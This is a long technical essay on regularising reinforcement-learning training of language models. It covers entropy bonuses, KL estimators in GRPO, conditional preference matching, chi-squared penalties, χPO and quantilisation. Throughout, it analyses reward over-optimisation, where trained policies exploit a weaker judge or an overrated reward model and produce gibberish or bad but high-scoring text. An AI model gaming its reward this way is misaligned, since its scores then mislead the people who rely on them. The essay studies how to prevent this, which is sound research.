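Many teams add a small entropy bonus when training a model to solve maths problems, so that it keeps trying different solutions. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a run in which a bonus weight of 0.005 made the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B explode by step 40, though a weight of 0.001 did not.

The counting argument implies that even the smaller weight was too high. *TRE* (2026) gives the vocabulary of such models as about 150,000 tokens. If 100 of these are sensible at each step, random text has about 7.3 nats more entropy per token than sensible text. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and the entropy bonus is summed over tokens. Random text would then score higher than the correct answer after 27 tokens at a weight of 0.005, and after 137 at 0.001. Worked solutions are often longer than 137 tokens,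 so the optimum at either weight would be random text. Yet training at the smaller weight stayed stable, which is another sign that a policy can remain far from a bad optimum.

*TRE* attributes the damage to errors that build up over a long solution. If the bonus shifts even 0.1% of the probability at each step to tokens that ruin the reasoning, only 37% of 1,000-token solutions avoid them. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, a bonus weight of 0.01 reduced performance by 30% even at the shortest horizon the researchers tested.

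The effect of an entropy bonus varies a lot between setups. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) cites mathematical tasks on which changing the bonus's size made no difference to accuracy. *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that entropy was hard enough to manage that training steered it towards a target of 0.55 from both directions, instead of only preventing it from falling. The paper points to the large space of multilingual tokens over which the model spreads its probability as a source of this difficulty. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) says that the policy can collapse onto a few outputs if the bonus's weight is too small and becomes excessively random if it is too large.

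We would expect high entropy and low accuracy from a policy that had started writing nonsense, but a policy that writes fluent, varied and wrong solutions would also produce them.

### An ordinary KL penalty and a weak judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a test of the usual KL penalty. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on scores from a judge, built from Qwen3-14B, that graded responses without reasoning first. They tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, then had a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, grade the results. The policies exploited the weaker judge's errors to a similar degree at every weight.

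This range includes no penalty, very weak penalties and the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, although the two reward scales differ. The result is evidence that an ordinary KL penalty can fail to prevent over-optimisation, but it is weaker evidence about nonsense, because a judge can also overrate readable text. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the penalty limits how far the policy can move towards a faulty reward but does not correct the reward, which is a reason to expect such failures. The paper calls the penalty a last-resort hedge and recommends improving the reward.

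It is hard to estimate from published work how often training produces nonsense, because a team that sees gibberish halfway through a run will usually stop, change a setting and publish the next attempt. Verma (2026) argues in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book organised around failed runs, that the published record mostly consists of the few runs that worked. In one of the book's failed runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

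### How the penalty works in code

Training software estimates the KL divergence from responses the policy has just written, so the estimate can miss rare nonsense. If a policy writes nonsense once in a thousand responses, a batch of 256 contains none about three times out of four, and the nonsense then affects neither the estimated penalty nor the average reward.

The choice of formula matters as well. Write ρ for the ratio π/π_ref at a sampled token. Two common estimators are

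k1 = log ρ and k3 = 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ.

The k1 and k3 estimators both give the correct KL divergence when averaged over the policy's samples. A single k1 estimate can be negative even though the divergence never is, while k3 is never negative and usually varies less.

Training needs the gradient of the penalty, the direction in which to change the model's parameters, and a correct estimate of the penalty doesn't guarantee a correct gradient. The software can either subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO usually does, or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate it directly. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, adds the k3 estimate to the loss.

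With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient is zero on average. The reference model is frozen, so only the gradient of log π remains. Its average over the policy's own samples is the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1. The code still reports a sensible divergence, but the penalty does not, on average, move the policy towards the reference model.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared the options by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 math problems. A program checked the answers, and β was between 0.05 and 1.

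| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the penalty | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable, but less accurate than k1 in the reward |

For Qwen at β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward beat using k3 in the loss by an average relative margin of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training data. "Collapse" here refers to test accuracy, which sometimes fell to almost nothing. Accuracy can fall because the model writes gibberish, but also because it gives answers in a format that the checking program can't read.

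*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) derives how strongly each version pushes back when the policy makes a response ρ times as likely as the reference model does. If a whole response is treated as one choice, the correct gradient pushes back in proportion to log ρ, while k3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, pushes back in proportion to 1 − 1/ρ. The second quantity stays below 1 however large ρ becomes. For a response that has become 22,000 times as likely, it is just under 1, while log ρ is about 10.

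Using k3 in the loss penalises nonsense much less. Shah and colleagues note that it follows the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses. The forward divergence is large when the policy stops writing what the reference model would write, but it is much less sensitive to anything new the policy adds. In the earlier two-group example, with one-in-a-million nonsense, a policy that writes nonsense half the time has an ordinary KL divergence of 6.2 nats but a forward divergence of only 0.69 nats. Making nonsense a million times rarer in the reference model leaves the forward divergence almost unchanged.

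With a forward penalty, the optimal policy in this example puts about 1 − β/Δ of its probability on nonsense when the nonsense's reward advantage Δ is well above β. At β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.5, that is 80%, compared with 0.015% under the ordinary penalty. A response keeps gaining probability as long as its reward exceeds the policy's average by more than β.

The calculation describes the optimum, but a real GRPO run may never sample a nonsense response with a one-in-a-million probability. Many GRPO runs also take their reward from a program that checks answers, which gives gibberish no advantage. The danger is greatest when a team combines GRPO with a learned reward model, because the penalty in the code then protects much less against overrated nonsense than you would expect from the formula for KL-regularised RLHF.

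Most modern implementations, Lambert reports, keep β fixed during a run instead of steering the divergence towards a target.

### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training models on long chains of reasoning, drops the KL term on the grounds that these models have to move far from their starting point. It also replaces the reward model with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else, because models tend to exploit learned rewards.

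The rule gives a response made entirely of gibberish a score of −1, so the objective doesn't favour it. But the rule scores only the final answer, so unreadable reasoning that ends in the right number scores as well as a clear solution. Without a KL term, nothing in the objective favours the readable version. Gibberish tokens did appear in the training of the language model ZAYA1-8B, discussed below under token-level restrictions.

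Dropping the penalty can also make training less stable. Shah and colleagues used asynchronous training, where the policy learns from text written by an older copy of itself, as is common in large training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, allowing a high level of delay. Training became unstable without a KL penalty, but either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilised it at a weight of only 0.005.

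Another option is to keep the penalty and occasionally replace the reference model with the current policy. A recipe called ProRL does this, and Liu and colleagues say the replacements avoid the loss of performance that leads others to drop the penalty. But replacing the reference can also weaken the penalty on meaningless responses. If the policy has drifted from writing one meaningless response in a million to one in a hundred, replacement lowers the divergence needed to write only meaningless responses from 13.8 nats to 4.6.

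## How does a threshold on reference probability work?

Unrestricted preference matching (PM) pushed OPT-1.3B towards random text, and its objective contained no reference model to prevent this. Xiao and colleagues reintroduced the reference model in conditional PM, which sets a threshold on a response's probability under that model. Responses above the threshold keep the PM objective, and responses below it get a KL penalty.

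### How a reference model can erase a preference

PM is meant to stop the reference model's imbalances from carrying over to the trained policy. At β = 1, the optimal policy's odds between two responses are the reference model's odds multiplied by the reward model's. If 30% of people prefer response a to response b, and the reference model generates a once for every 99 times it generates b, the policy's odds of a over b are 3/7 × 1/99, so a gets only 0.43% of the pair's probability. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases like this, where a minority preference almost disappears from the model's output.

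The reference model can also outweigh the majority's preference. The effects of the reward and the reference model add in log probability, so the optimal policy gives the worse response a higher probability whenever the reference model's log odds in its favour exceed the reward gap divided by β. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, identify the same condition as a failure point for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Under that condition, DPO can keep lowering its training loss while the policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

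Lowering β weakens the reference model's influence but exaggerates the preferences learned by the reward model. If the reference model assigns equal probability to two responses and 70% of people prefer one of them, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 gives the preferred response more than 99.9% of their combined probability. Xiao and colleagues add that a β other than 1 might still help in practice, since a learned reward model is often badly calibrated and β rescales its scores.

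When two responses were generated for each prompt, the reference models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B usually gave one of them nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's preferences were spread more evenly. Length is the suspected cause. If each token lowers the log-probability by about one nat, a 100-token reply is e⁵⁰ times as likely as a 150-token one. At β = 1, the longer reply would then need a reward 50 points higher to be equally likely under the optimal policy.

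These pairs probably overstate how many opinions are lost, though. People can express the same opinion in many strings, and there are far more long strings than short ones. The chance that a model's reply expresses a given opinion is the total probability of all the replies that express it, which can be large even if each one is rare.

### The term that matches preferences

PM needs a term R(π), added to the reward, that makes the optimal probabilities proportional to exp(r). Suppose there are k possible responses with rewards r₁, …, r_k. Training maximises

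Σ π_i · (r_i + R(π_i)),

with the probabilities π_i summing to 1. At the maximum, the derivative for each response must satisfy

r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) + λ = 0,

where λ is the multiplier that enforces the sum. If the probabilities are to be proportional to exp(r), then r_i must equal log π_i plus a constant that is the same for every response. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant.

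The left side is the derivative of π · R(π), so integrating both sides and dividing by π leaves

R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ don't affect which policy is best, because C₁ adds the same amount to every policy's objective and the average of C₂/π is always k·C₂. The only remaining term is −log π, which is the entropy bonus of weight 1 described earlier. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, an older method, uses the same term with a tunable weight.

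Xiao and colleagues argue that replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence (the family of measures that includes KL) wouldn't remove the reference model's bias, because the reference probability would still multiply the result.

PM matches preferences between individual strings, so the number of ways to phrase an opinion can distort how often the policy expresses it, even when every string makes sense. If people like two opinions equally, but one has 1,000 acceptable phrasings and the other has 10, and every phrasing has the same reward, the PM policy expresses the first opinion 99% of the time.

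### Restricting the term to a set of responses

Conditional PM divides the responses to a prompt into a set M(x), intended to hold the meaningful ones, and everything else. Ideally the policy would give zero probability to anything outside M(x). Xiao and colleagues found this impractical to optimise because it imposes a separate constraint on every excluded string, so they used a penalty instead. The policy maximises the average of

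- r(x,y) − log π(y|x) for responses in M(x), and
- r(x,y) − log( π(y|x)/ε ) for all others,

where ε is a small positive number.

The optimum follows from the derivation for the KL penalty. Let w(y) be 1 inside M(x) and ε outside it. Both lines then become r − log(π/w), which has the same form as the KL objective at β = 1 with w in place of the reference model. The optimal policy is therefore

π*(y|x) = w(y) · exp(r(x,y)) / Z(x),

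where Z(x) again makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses in the set have probabilities proportional to exp(r), and those outside it have probabilities proportional to ε·exp(r).

This gives the result that Xiao and colleagues state as Theorem 4. Among the responses in M(x), the optimal policy's probabilities are

π*(y | M(x), x) = exp(r(x,y)) / Σ exp(r(x,y′)),

with the sum running only over responses y′ in M(x). The theorem holds for any choice of the set, including one full of gibberish, and for any positive ε. It fixes the proportions within the set but leaves open how often the policy writes something from the set at all.

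The answer to that depends on ε. If A is the sum of exp(r) over M(x) and B is the sum over everything else, the probability of a response outside the set is

εB / (A + εB).

As ε goes to zero, this also goes to zero, and the policy generates only responses from M(x). Xiao and colleagues point out this limit, which in theory solves the problem completely.

### Why a fixed ε is not enough

B contains a term for every excluded string, so it grows with the number of strings. The size of ε that would be small enough follows from rewriting the objective outside the set as

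r(x,y) + log ε − log π(y|x).

Choosing ε has the same effect as subtracting log(1/ε) from the reward of every excluded response and then running unrestricted PM. With ε = 10⁻⁶, excluded responses lose 13.8 points. In the earlier example of 20-token strings, 10⁴⁰ of the 10⁹⁴ strings were sensible, and they needed a reward advantage of 124 points to receive half the probability. If M(x) contains exactly the sensible strings and the reward model scores them no higher than the rest, ε has to be below 10⁻⁵⁴ for them to receive more than half. For 200-token strings, it has to be below 10⁻⁵⁴⁰.

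A program can work with such an ε by storing its logarithm, but the penalties are far larger than ordinary differences in reward. The policy starts out as a copy of the reference model, which will sometimes write responses outside the set. If each of these responses loses 1,240 points, the penalty makes up most of the training signal, and a difference of one or two points between good answers is hard to learn from. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off in general terms, saying that a smaller ε discourages meaningless text more strongly but makes the optimisation harder.

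### What the authors used instead

Two choices turn the theory into a training objective. Xiao and colleagues assume that ordinary text has a fairly high probability under the reference model, so they define the set by a threshold α:

M(x) = { y : π_ref(y|x) ≥ α }.

They also replace the fixed ε with the reference probability of the response itself. The policy then maximises the average of

- r(x,y) − log π(y|x) if π_ref(y|x) ≥ α, and
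- r(x,y) − log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) if π_ref(y|x) < α.

Below the threshold, the optimal probabilities are proportional to π_ref·exp(r). As under an ordinary KL penalty, nonsense then gains no advantage from sheer numbers.

But this choice of ε also removes the guarantee that responses below the threshold are excluded, because that guarantee requires ε to go to zero. Below the threshold, the penalty is the ordinary KL penalty with β = 1, so the policy can still put high probability on meaningless responses that the reward model overrates.

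The threshold gives only limited extra protection compared with KL RLHF at the same β. Conditional PM leaves the weight of every excluded response unchanged and multiplies the weight of every response in M(x) by 1/π_ref. Since π_ref is at least α in the set, this factor is at most 1/α, so the odds of nonsense against responses in the set fall by at most a factor of 10 when α = 0.1 and 3.3 when α = 0.3. This reduction is small compared with the effect of a reward error of a few points, which can multiply the odds by thousands. If no response reaches the threshold, the method is identical to KL RLHF.

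A made-up example shows the effect on good answers as well. Someone asks for a one-word recommendation of a hot drink, with β = 1 and α = 0.1. The reward model gives the three sensible answers the same score, so KL RLHF would keep the reference probabilities if nonsense had that score too. In the last two columns, nonsense scores 13.8 points above the sensible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Conditional PM, equal rewards | KL RLHF, overrated nonsense | Conditional PM, overrated nonsense |
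|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 80% | 48.8% | 40% | 32.8% |
| Coffee | 15% | 48.8% | 7.5% | 32.8% |
| Cocoa | 5% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Nonsense | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 50% | 32.8% |

Conditional PM gives coffee the same probability as tea, as intended. But cocoa falls below the threshold and loses half of its already small probability, although people like it just as much. The answers that most need protection from the reference model's bias are the ones it gives the lowest probability, and a threshold treats those answers like nonsense. A hard ban would remove both the nonsense in the last column and the cocoa.

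### Whole responses or single tokens?

The definition of M(x) compares α with the probability of a whole response. Xiao and colleagues tried α = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, which are very high thresholds for a whole response. Probabilities sum to 1, so at most 1/α responses can pass, or ten at α = 0.1 and three at α = 0.3. A 256-token reply would pass the 0.3 threshold only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities were at least 99.5%.

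Open-ended chat replies fall far short of this. The Llama model that Xiao and colleagues trained with KL RLHF at β = 1 stayed very close to its reference model, and its replies averaged 108 tokens with an apparent entropy of 1.05 nats per token. A typical reply therefore had a reference probability of around 10⁻⁵⁰. With a threshold on whole responses, M(x) would be empty for almost every prompt, and all three values of α would reproduce KL RLHF. But even at α = 0.5, the average reply was about twice as long as with KL RLHF.

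So the experiments most likely applied α to each token. This would be a small code change, because RLHF implementations usually compute the penalty token by token already. A token with a reference probability of at least α would contribute −log π, and any other token would contribute the usual −log(π/π_ref).

Theorem 4 also holds for this version if M(x) is the set of responses in which every token passes. For other responses, the weight w(y) is the product of the reference probabilities of the tokens that fail. With α = 0.3, for example, a three-token response with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.35 and 0.02 gets a weight of 0.02, while KL RLHF would give it 0.0042. If the effect on later tokens is ignored, the limit of 1/α on the extra protection now applies at each step, so the advantage of text made of passing tokens can grow over a long reply.

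The number of tokens that can pass at each step is still at most 1/α. At α = 0.5, only one token can pass, apart from exact ties, so only one complete response per prompt can belong to M(x). Theorem 4 then shows only that this response gets 100% of the set's probability, and guarantees nothing about the preference between any two responses. The same is true if the threshold applies to whole responses, since two responses can't both have a probability above one half.

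### The experiments

Xiao and colleagues compared conditional PM with KL RLHF on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using three values of β for each model and the same split of the chatbot dataset as for unrestricted PM. Their main measure, the PM divergence, is the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reward model's preferences over two responses to a test prompt, averaged over the test prompts. The trained model's preference for y₁ is its probability of y₁ divided by its combined probability of both responses. A PM divergence of zero means that the two models' preferences match perfectly.

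The results for Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the value that the theory requires, were as follows.

| Training | PM divergence | Average length (tokens) | Perplexity | Entropy | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| Conditional PM, α = 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Conditional PM, α = 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Conditional PM, α = 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 | 0.56 | 0.22 |

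Conditional PM had a lower PM divergence than KL RLHF in all 18 combinations of model, α and β. With OPT-1.3B, the largest improvement was at β = 0.1 and α = 0.5, where the divergence fell from 1.16 to 0.68. Conditional PM also kept the trained OPT policy's perplexity between 6.8 and 20.8, compared with more than 2,300 after unrestricted PM. This is good evidence that restoring a KL penalty for improbable text stops the drift towards random tokens.

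The abstract reports that PM divergence improved by 29% to 41%. Those figures are for each model's best setting, β = 1 for Llama and β = 0.1 for OPT. At the other values of β, the best α improved the divergence by only 13% to 26%. The 41% improvement came at α = 0.5, where M(x) contains at most one response, so Theorem 4 can't explain it.

If the reward model's preferences were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that gave the two responses in every pair equal probability would have an average PM divergence of 0.31, and one that confidently picked a response at random from each pair would have 1. The best result for Llama at β = 1 was 1.57. This may be because its reward model's preferences are much more extreme than an even spread, or because the trained model is often confident in the response that the reward model scores lower. In either case, conditional PM reduced the mismatch but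 left most of it.

### Why the responses became longer

At α = 0.1, the average length for Llama was 256 tokens at all three values of β, and for OPT it was 256 or 257. Different settings are unlikely to give the same average by chance, so 256 was almost certainly the generation limit, and nearly every reply must have reached it. At α = 0.3, the averages of 246 to 257 tokens suggest that most replies did. The method is meant to produce natural text, but most of its replies seem to have been cut off before they were finished.

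The objective probably explains the longer replies. Every token above the threshold contributes −log π, which is never negative, so continuing a reply can only add to the objective as long as the tokens pass. Under the KL penalty, an extra token lowers the objective on average, or leaves it unchanged if the policy agrees with the reference model. At one nat per token and β = 1, another 100 passing tokens add about 100 points, far more than a reward model is likely to subtract for rambling. Consistent with this, as β rose from 0.1 to 1 and the reward counted for less, Llama's replies at α = 0.5 grew from 207 to 227 tokens, while those from KL RLHF shrank from 131 to 108.

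Length may also account for some of the improvement in PM divergence. Xiao and colleagues suspected that differences in length make the probabilities of two responses lopsided. If nearly all replies stop at 256 tokens, those differences mostly disappear, and the trained model's preferences can become less extreme without matching the reward model's any better. Comparing against a KL-trained model that also had to write 256 tokens every time would have helped to show how much of the improvement came from length.

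The fall in entropy from 1.05 under KL RLHF to 0.56 at α = 0.1 is harder to explain, because the term −log π is supposed to encourage variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy concentrates on responses above the threshold. But perplexity rose from 4.82 to 10.73, whereas an average entropy of 0.56 nats per token would correspond to a perplexity of only 1.75 if all replies were equally predictable. A minority of very unpredictable replies must be raising the average perplexity. For instance, a perplexity of 77 in 13% of replies and close to 1 in the rest would give roughly both figures. Many replies could be highly predictable because they continue past their natural end and repeat themselves, but neither the published numbers nor the paper's sample responses, which come from unrestricted PM, can confirm this.

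A lower α also let the policy move further from the reference model. If the reported KL values are averages per token, the divergence for a whole reply was about 1 nat under KL RLHF, 18 nats under conditional PM at α = 0.3, and 56 nats at α = 0.1. Both conditional PM figures exceed the 13.8 nats a policy needs to write only nonsense that the reference model would produce one time in a million. On these figures, conditional PM constrains the policy less than KL RLHF does, though more than unrestricted PM.

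At β = 1, lowering α from 0.5 to 0.1 doubled Llama's perplexity and tripled OPT's, from 6.78 to 20.82. The results therefore look less robust to the choice of α than Xiao and colleagues describe. They recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5 to balance matching preferences against keeping perplexity low.

None of the five measures involves human readers. If the reward model overrates rambling or broken text, a policy that produces such text would look well aligned. Having people blindly compare replies from the two kinds of training would have been a more direct test, particularly of whether they mind the extra length.

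The paper has since appeared in a special issue of the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* on statistical science in AI, according to the University of Pennsylvania. Xiao and colleagues list their models' small size as a limitation and expect preference matching to work better on larger ones. They also say that using the reference model to judge whether text is natural is somewhat arbitrary, and that a more principled test would probably improve the results.

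## Do steeper penalties or caps on the probability ratio work better?

Conditional PM changes its objective at a threshold. Other remedies use the same objective for every response, but they either penalise increases in an improbable response's probability much more heavily than KL does or cap those increases. These remedies don't need a definition of which responses are meaningful.

### A penalty on the ratio itself

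Write ρ for the probability ratio π/π_ref of a whole response. The KL divergence is the average of log ρ over the policy's responses. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E_π[ρ] − 1 = E_ref[(ρ − 1)²].

A response that has become 22,000 times as likely counts as 10 in the first average and 22,000 in the second.

Suppose training maximises E[r] − (β/2)·χ². At the maximum, every response with positive probability satisfies r − βρ − λ = 0, where the multiplier λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The optimal ratio is therefore

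ρ(x,y) = (r(x,y) − λ)/β, or zero where this is negative.

The ratio grows linearly with r/β, whereas under KL it grows exponentially. In the earlier example, the reference model writes nonsense once in a million responses. If Δ/β is 20, the ratio is about 1 for sensible text and about 21 for nonsense. Nonsense then gets about 0.002% of the probability, compared with 99.8% under KL.

At β = 0.1, nonsense would need a reward advantage of about 50,000 to take half of the probability under the steeper penalty, compared with 1.38 under KL. If nonsense were a thousand times rarer in the reference model, the required advantage would be a thousand times larger under the steeper penalty but only 0.69 higher under KL.

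The chi-squared optimum can also give a response a probability of exactly zero, which the KL optimum never does. In the earlier example, most of the nonsense, which scored 5 points below sensible text, gets zero probability at β = 0.1. The strings that scored 3 points above sensible text rise from one in a billion to about 3 in 100 million, instead of taking most of the probability as they do under KL. But a good answer that the reward model badly underrates also gets zero probability.

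The steeper penalty also helps with heavy-tailed rewards. If the reward has standard deviation σ under the reference model, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain in average reward to σ·√χ². So a heavy-tailed reward with finite variance can't give an unlimited gain at almost no chi-squared divergence. This limit doesn't cover the t⁻² reward used earlier, which has infinite variance, but the policies that exploited it still incur a large penalty. Between the first and second rows of the table for that reward, the KL divergence falls from 0.60 to 0.13 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises from about 100 to about 10,000.

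### Why KL underestimates reward errors

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL is the wrong measure of how far to trust a reward model. If people compare responses from the reference model, the reward model learns to be accurate on those responses. Let e be its error on a response. In simplified form, the average error on the policy's responses satisfies

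E_π|e| = E_ref[ρ·|e|] ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(E_ref[e²]).

Suppose the reward model's only error is to overrate by 2 points some nonsense that the reference model writes once in a million responses. Its root-mean-square error on the reference model's responses is then only 0.002. A policy that writes this nonsense 1% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 from the reference model, so the formula allows an average error of 0.02, almost exactly the true figure. The policy's KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, although the reward model's average error is 10,000 times as large as under the reference model.

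### A one-line change to DPO

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into DPO. That method starts from the optimal policy under KL, for which r = β·log ρ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two responses, so DPO can train the policy directly on people's choices by maximising the average of

log σ( β·log ρ(chosen) − β·log ρ(rejected) ).

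The χPO method replaces log ρ with ρ + log ρ. It also clips the difference inside σ to between −2R and 2R, where true rewards lie between 0 and R.

The new expression comes from a mixed penalty, β·(χ²/2 + KL), whose optimal policy satisfies r = β·(ρ + log ρ) plus a constant. The penalty includes KL because chi-squared alone can reduce a probability to zero, and we can't tell from a ratio of zero how low the reward was. Any positive weight on the KL term gives the same theoretical guarantee.

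With χPO's mixed penalty, nonsense in the running example gets a probability of 18 in a million. In general, the optimal ratio is at most 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, that bound is about 11, compared with 22,000 under KL. Nonsense is still possible, because no string's probability falls to zero.

### What χPO guarantees

The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π′ that one might have wanted. The important quantity is the coverage coefficient C, the average of π′/π_ref over the responses of π′, which equals 1 plus its chi-squared divergence. With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy's true average reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

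V·e^(2R)·√( C·log(N/p)/n ),

where N is the number of policies under consideration, p is the allowed chance of failure, and V limits the reward differences that those policies can imply.

If a policy always gives a kind of answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, its C is 100. Matching that policy to within a given margin takes about 100 times as many comparisons as matching the reference model, whose C is 1. Guarantees for DPO depend on the largest C among all the policies under consideration. If one of those policies writes only nonsense that the reference model produces one time in a million, the largest C is at least a million.

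The theorem assumes that people compared responses drawn from the reference model, that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the policies considered include the optimal one. The factor e^(2R) is about 22,000 at R = 5, so the formula is more informative about how errors scale than about their size. The best β depends on C, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose β from data. The theorem also concerns average true reward, so it doesn't directly limit how often the policy produces nonsense.

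One example shows how DPO can fail. The reference model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half of the time. Two rare answers each have probability 1/(2n); one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other answers are worth 0. With n = 1,000 comparisons, about 14% of datasets contain neither rare answer, so the learner cannot tell which one is good. If it guesses wrong, the optimal KL policy at β = 0.05 gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the probability, while the optimal χPO policy gives it about 0.5%. Raising β to 0.2 reduces the KL policy's figure to 1% but leaves 7.5% on the common worthless answers.

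### Tests of χPO

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates averaged over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
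| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At each method's best setting, χPO and DPO differ by 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error. χPO does better when β is too small or training goes on too long. But the same β restrains χPO more than DPO, so the lower half of the table partly compares a strong penalty with a weak one. χPO's tolerance of bad settings is still useful, since nobody knows the best setting in advance. DPO's win rate of 0.5% suggests that its summaries had broken down, but we can't tell from it whether they were gibberish or readable but bad.

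χPO and DPO both learn offline, from a fixed set of comparisons. The policy generates nothing during training, so it can't come across an overrated string and get a reward for writing it again. But the training loss also says nothing directly about strings that are missing from the data. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses, and the lost probability has to go to responses outside the dataset. In the four-answer example this happens with DPO, whereas χPO raises the probability of the decent answer. The limit on χPO's ratio is a property of its optimum, though, and a finite dataset can't check it for every possible string.

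### The chi-squared penalty in online training

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested the penalty on policies that learn from their own output. Their theory assumes that the learned reward and the true reward have a positive correlation, c, over what the reference policy does. The true reward is then certain to improve if the gain in learned reward, measured in standard deviations, exceeds

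√( (1 − c²)·χ² ).

With c = 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations is enough. A policy that wrote only nonsense, to which the reference model gives a total probability of one in a million, would need a gain of about 600 standard deviations.

The theorem applies the penalty to how often the policy reaches each situation and what it does there. The usual penalty compares only the choices in each situation, and small differences in those choices can add up. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the learned reward favoured saving money. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's choices, but the patient's glucose went far outside the healthy range.

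The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | KL on choices | KL on visited states and choices | χ² on visited states and choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
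| Tomato-watering game | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 16.81 | same as on choices | 16.94 |

For insulin, nearly all the improvement came from penalising visited states, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. In the pandemic task, the best result was −10.24, from a KL penalty on states alone. In ordinary RLHF, each prompt leads to a single response, so penalising visited states is the same as penalising actions and brings no extra gain.

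The RLHF test trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against a 70-million-parameter reward model, and a much larger reward model stood in for the true reward. Without a penalty, the true reward fell to 9.16. Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference policy at five penalty weights, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL did so at two, 0.025 and 0.08. When GPT-4o-mini compared the replies with the reference model's, the median win rates were 52.8% for chi-squared and 51.5% for KL. All five chi-squared policies won between 52% and 54% of comparisons, but one KL policy exploited the reward model and won 12%.

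However, the KL penalty in this test was weaker than its name suggests, because Laidlaw and colleagues added the k3 estimator to the loss, where its push against a response levels off as ρ grows. The push from their chi-squared term, ρ + 1/ρ − 2, is proportional to ρ − 1/ρ, which has no upper limit. Subtracting a KL penalty from the reward instead might have narrowed the difference.

### Capping the ratio

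Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisation, which sets a hard limit on the ratio. A quantiliser ranks the reference model's possible outputs by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, weighted by reference probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a goal that may leave out something important.

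Every output in the top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely, and every other output gets zero. If h is any harm that is never negative, then

E_π[h] ≤ E_ref[h]/q.

With q = 0.01, nonsense that the reference model writes once in a million responses can appear at most once in 10,000, even if the reward model gives it an infinite score. According to MIRI, quantilisation is optimal among the strategies with this limit on harm. This is because, when no ratio may exceed 1/q, a policy gets the most reward by giving the best-scoring output as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, until the probability runs out.

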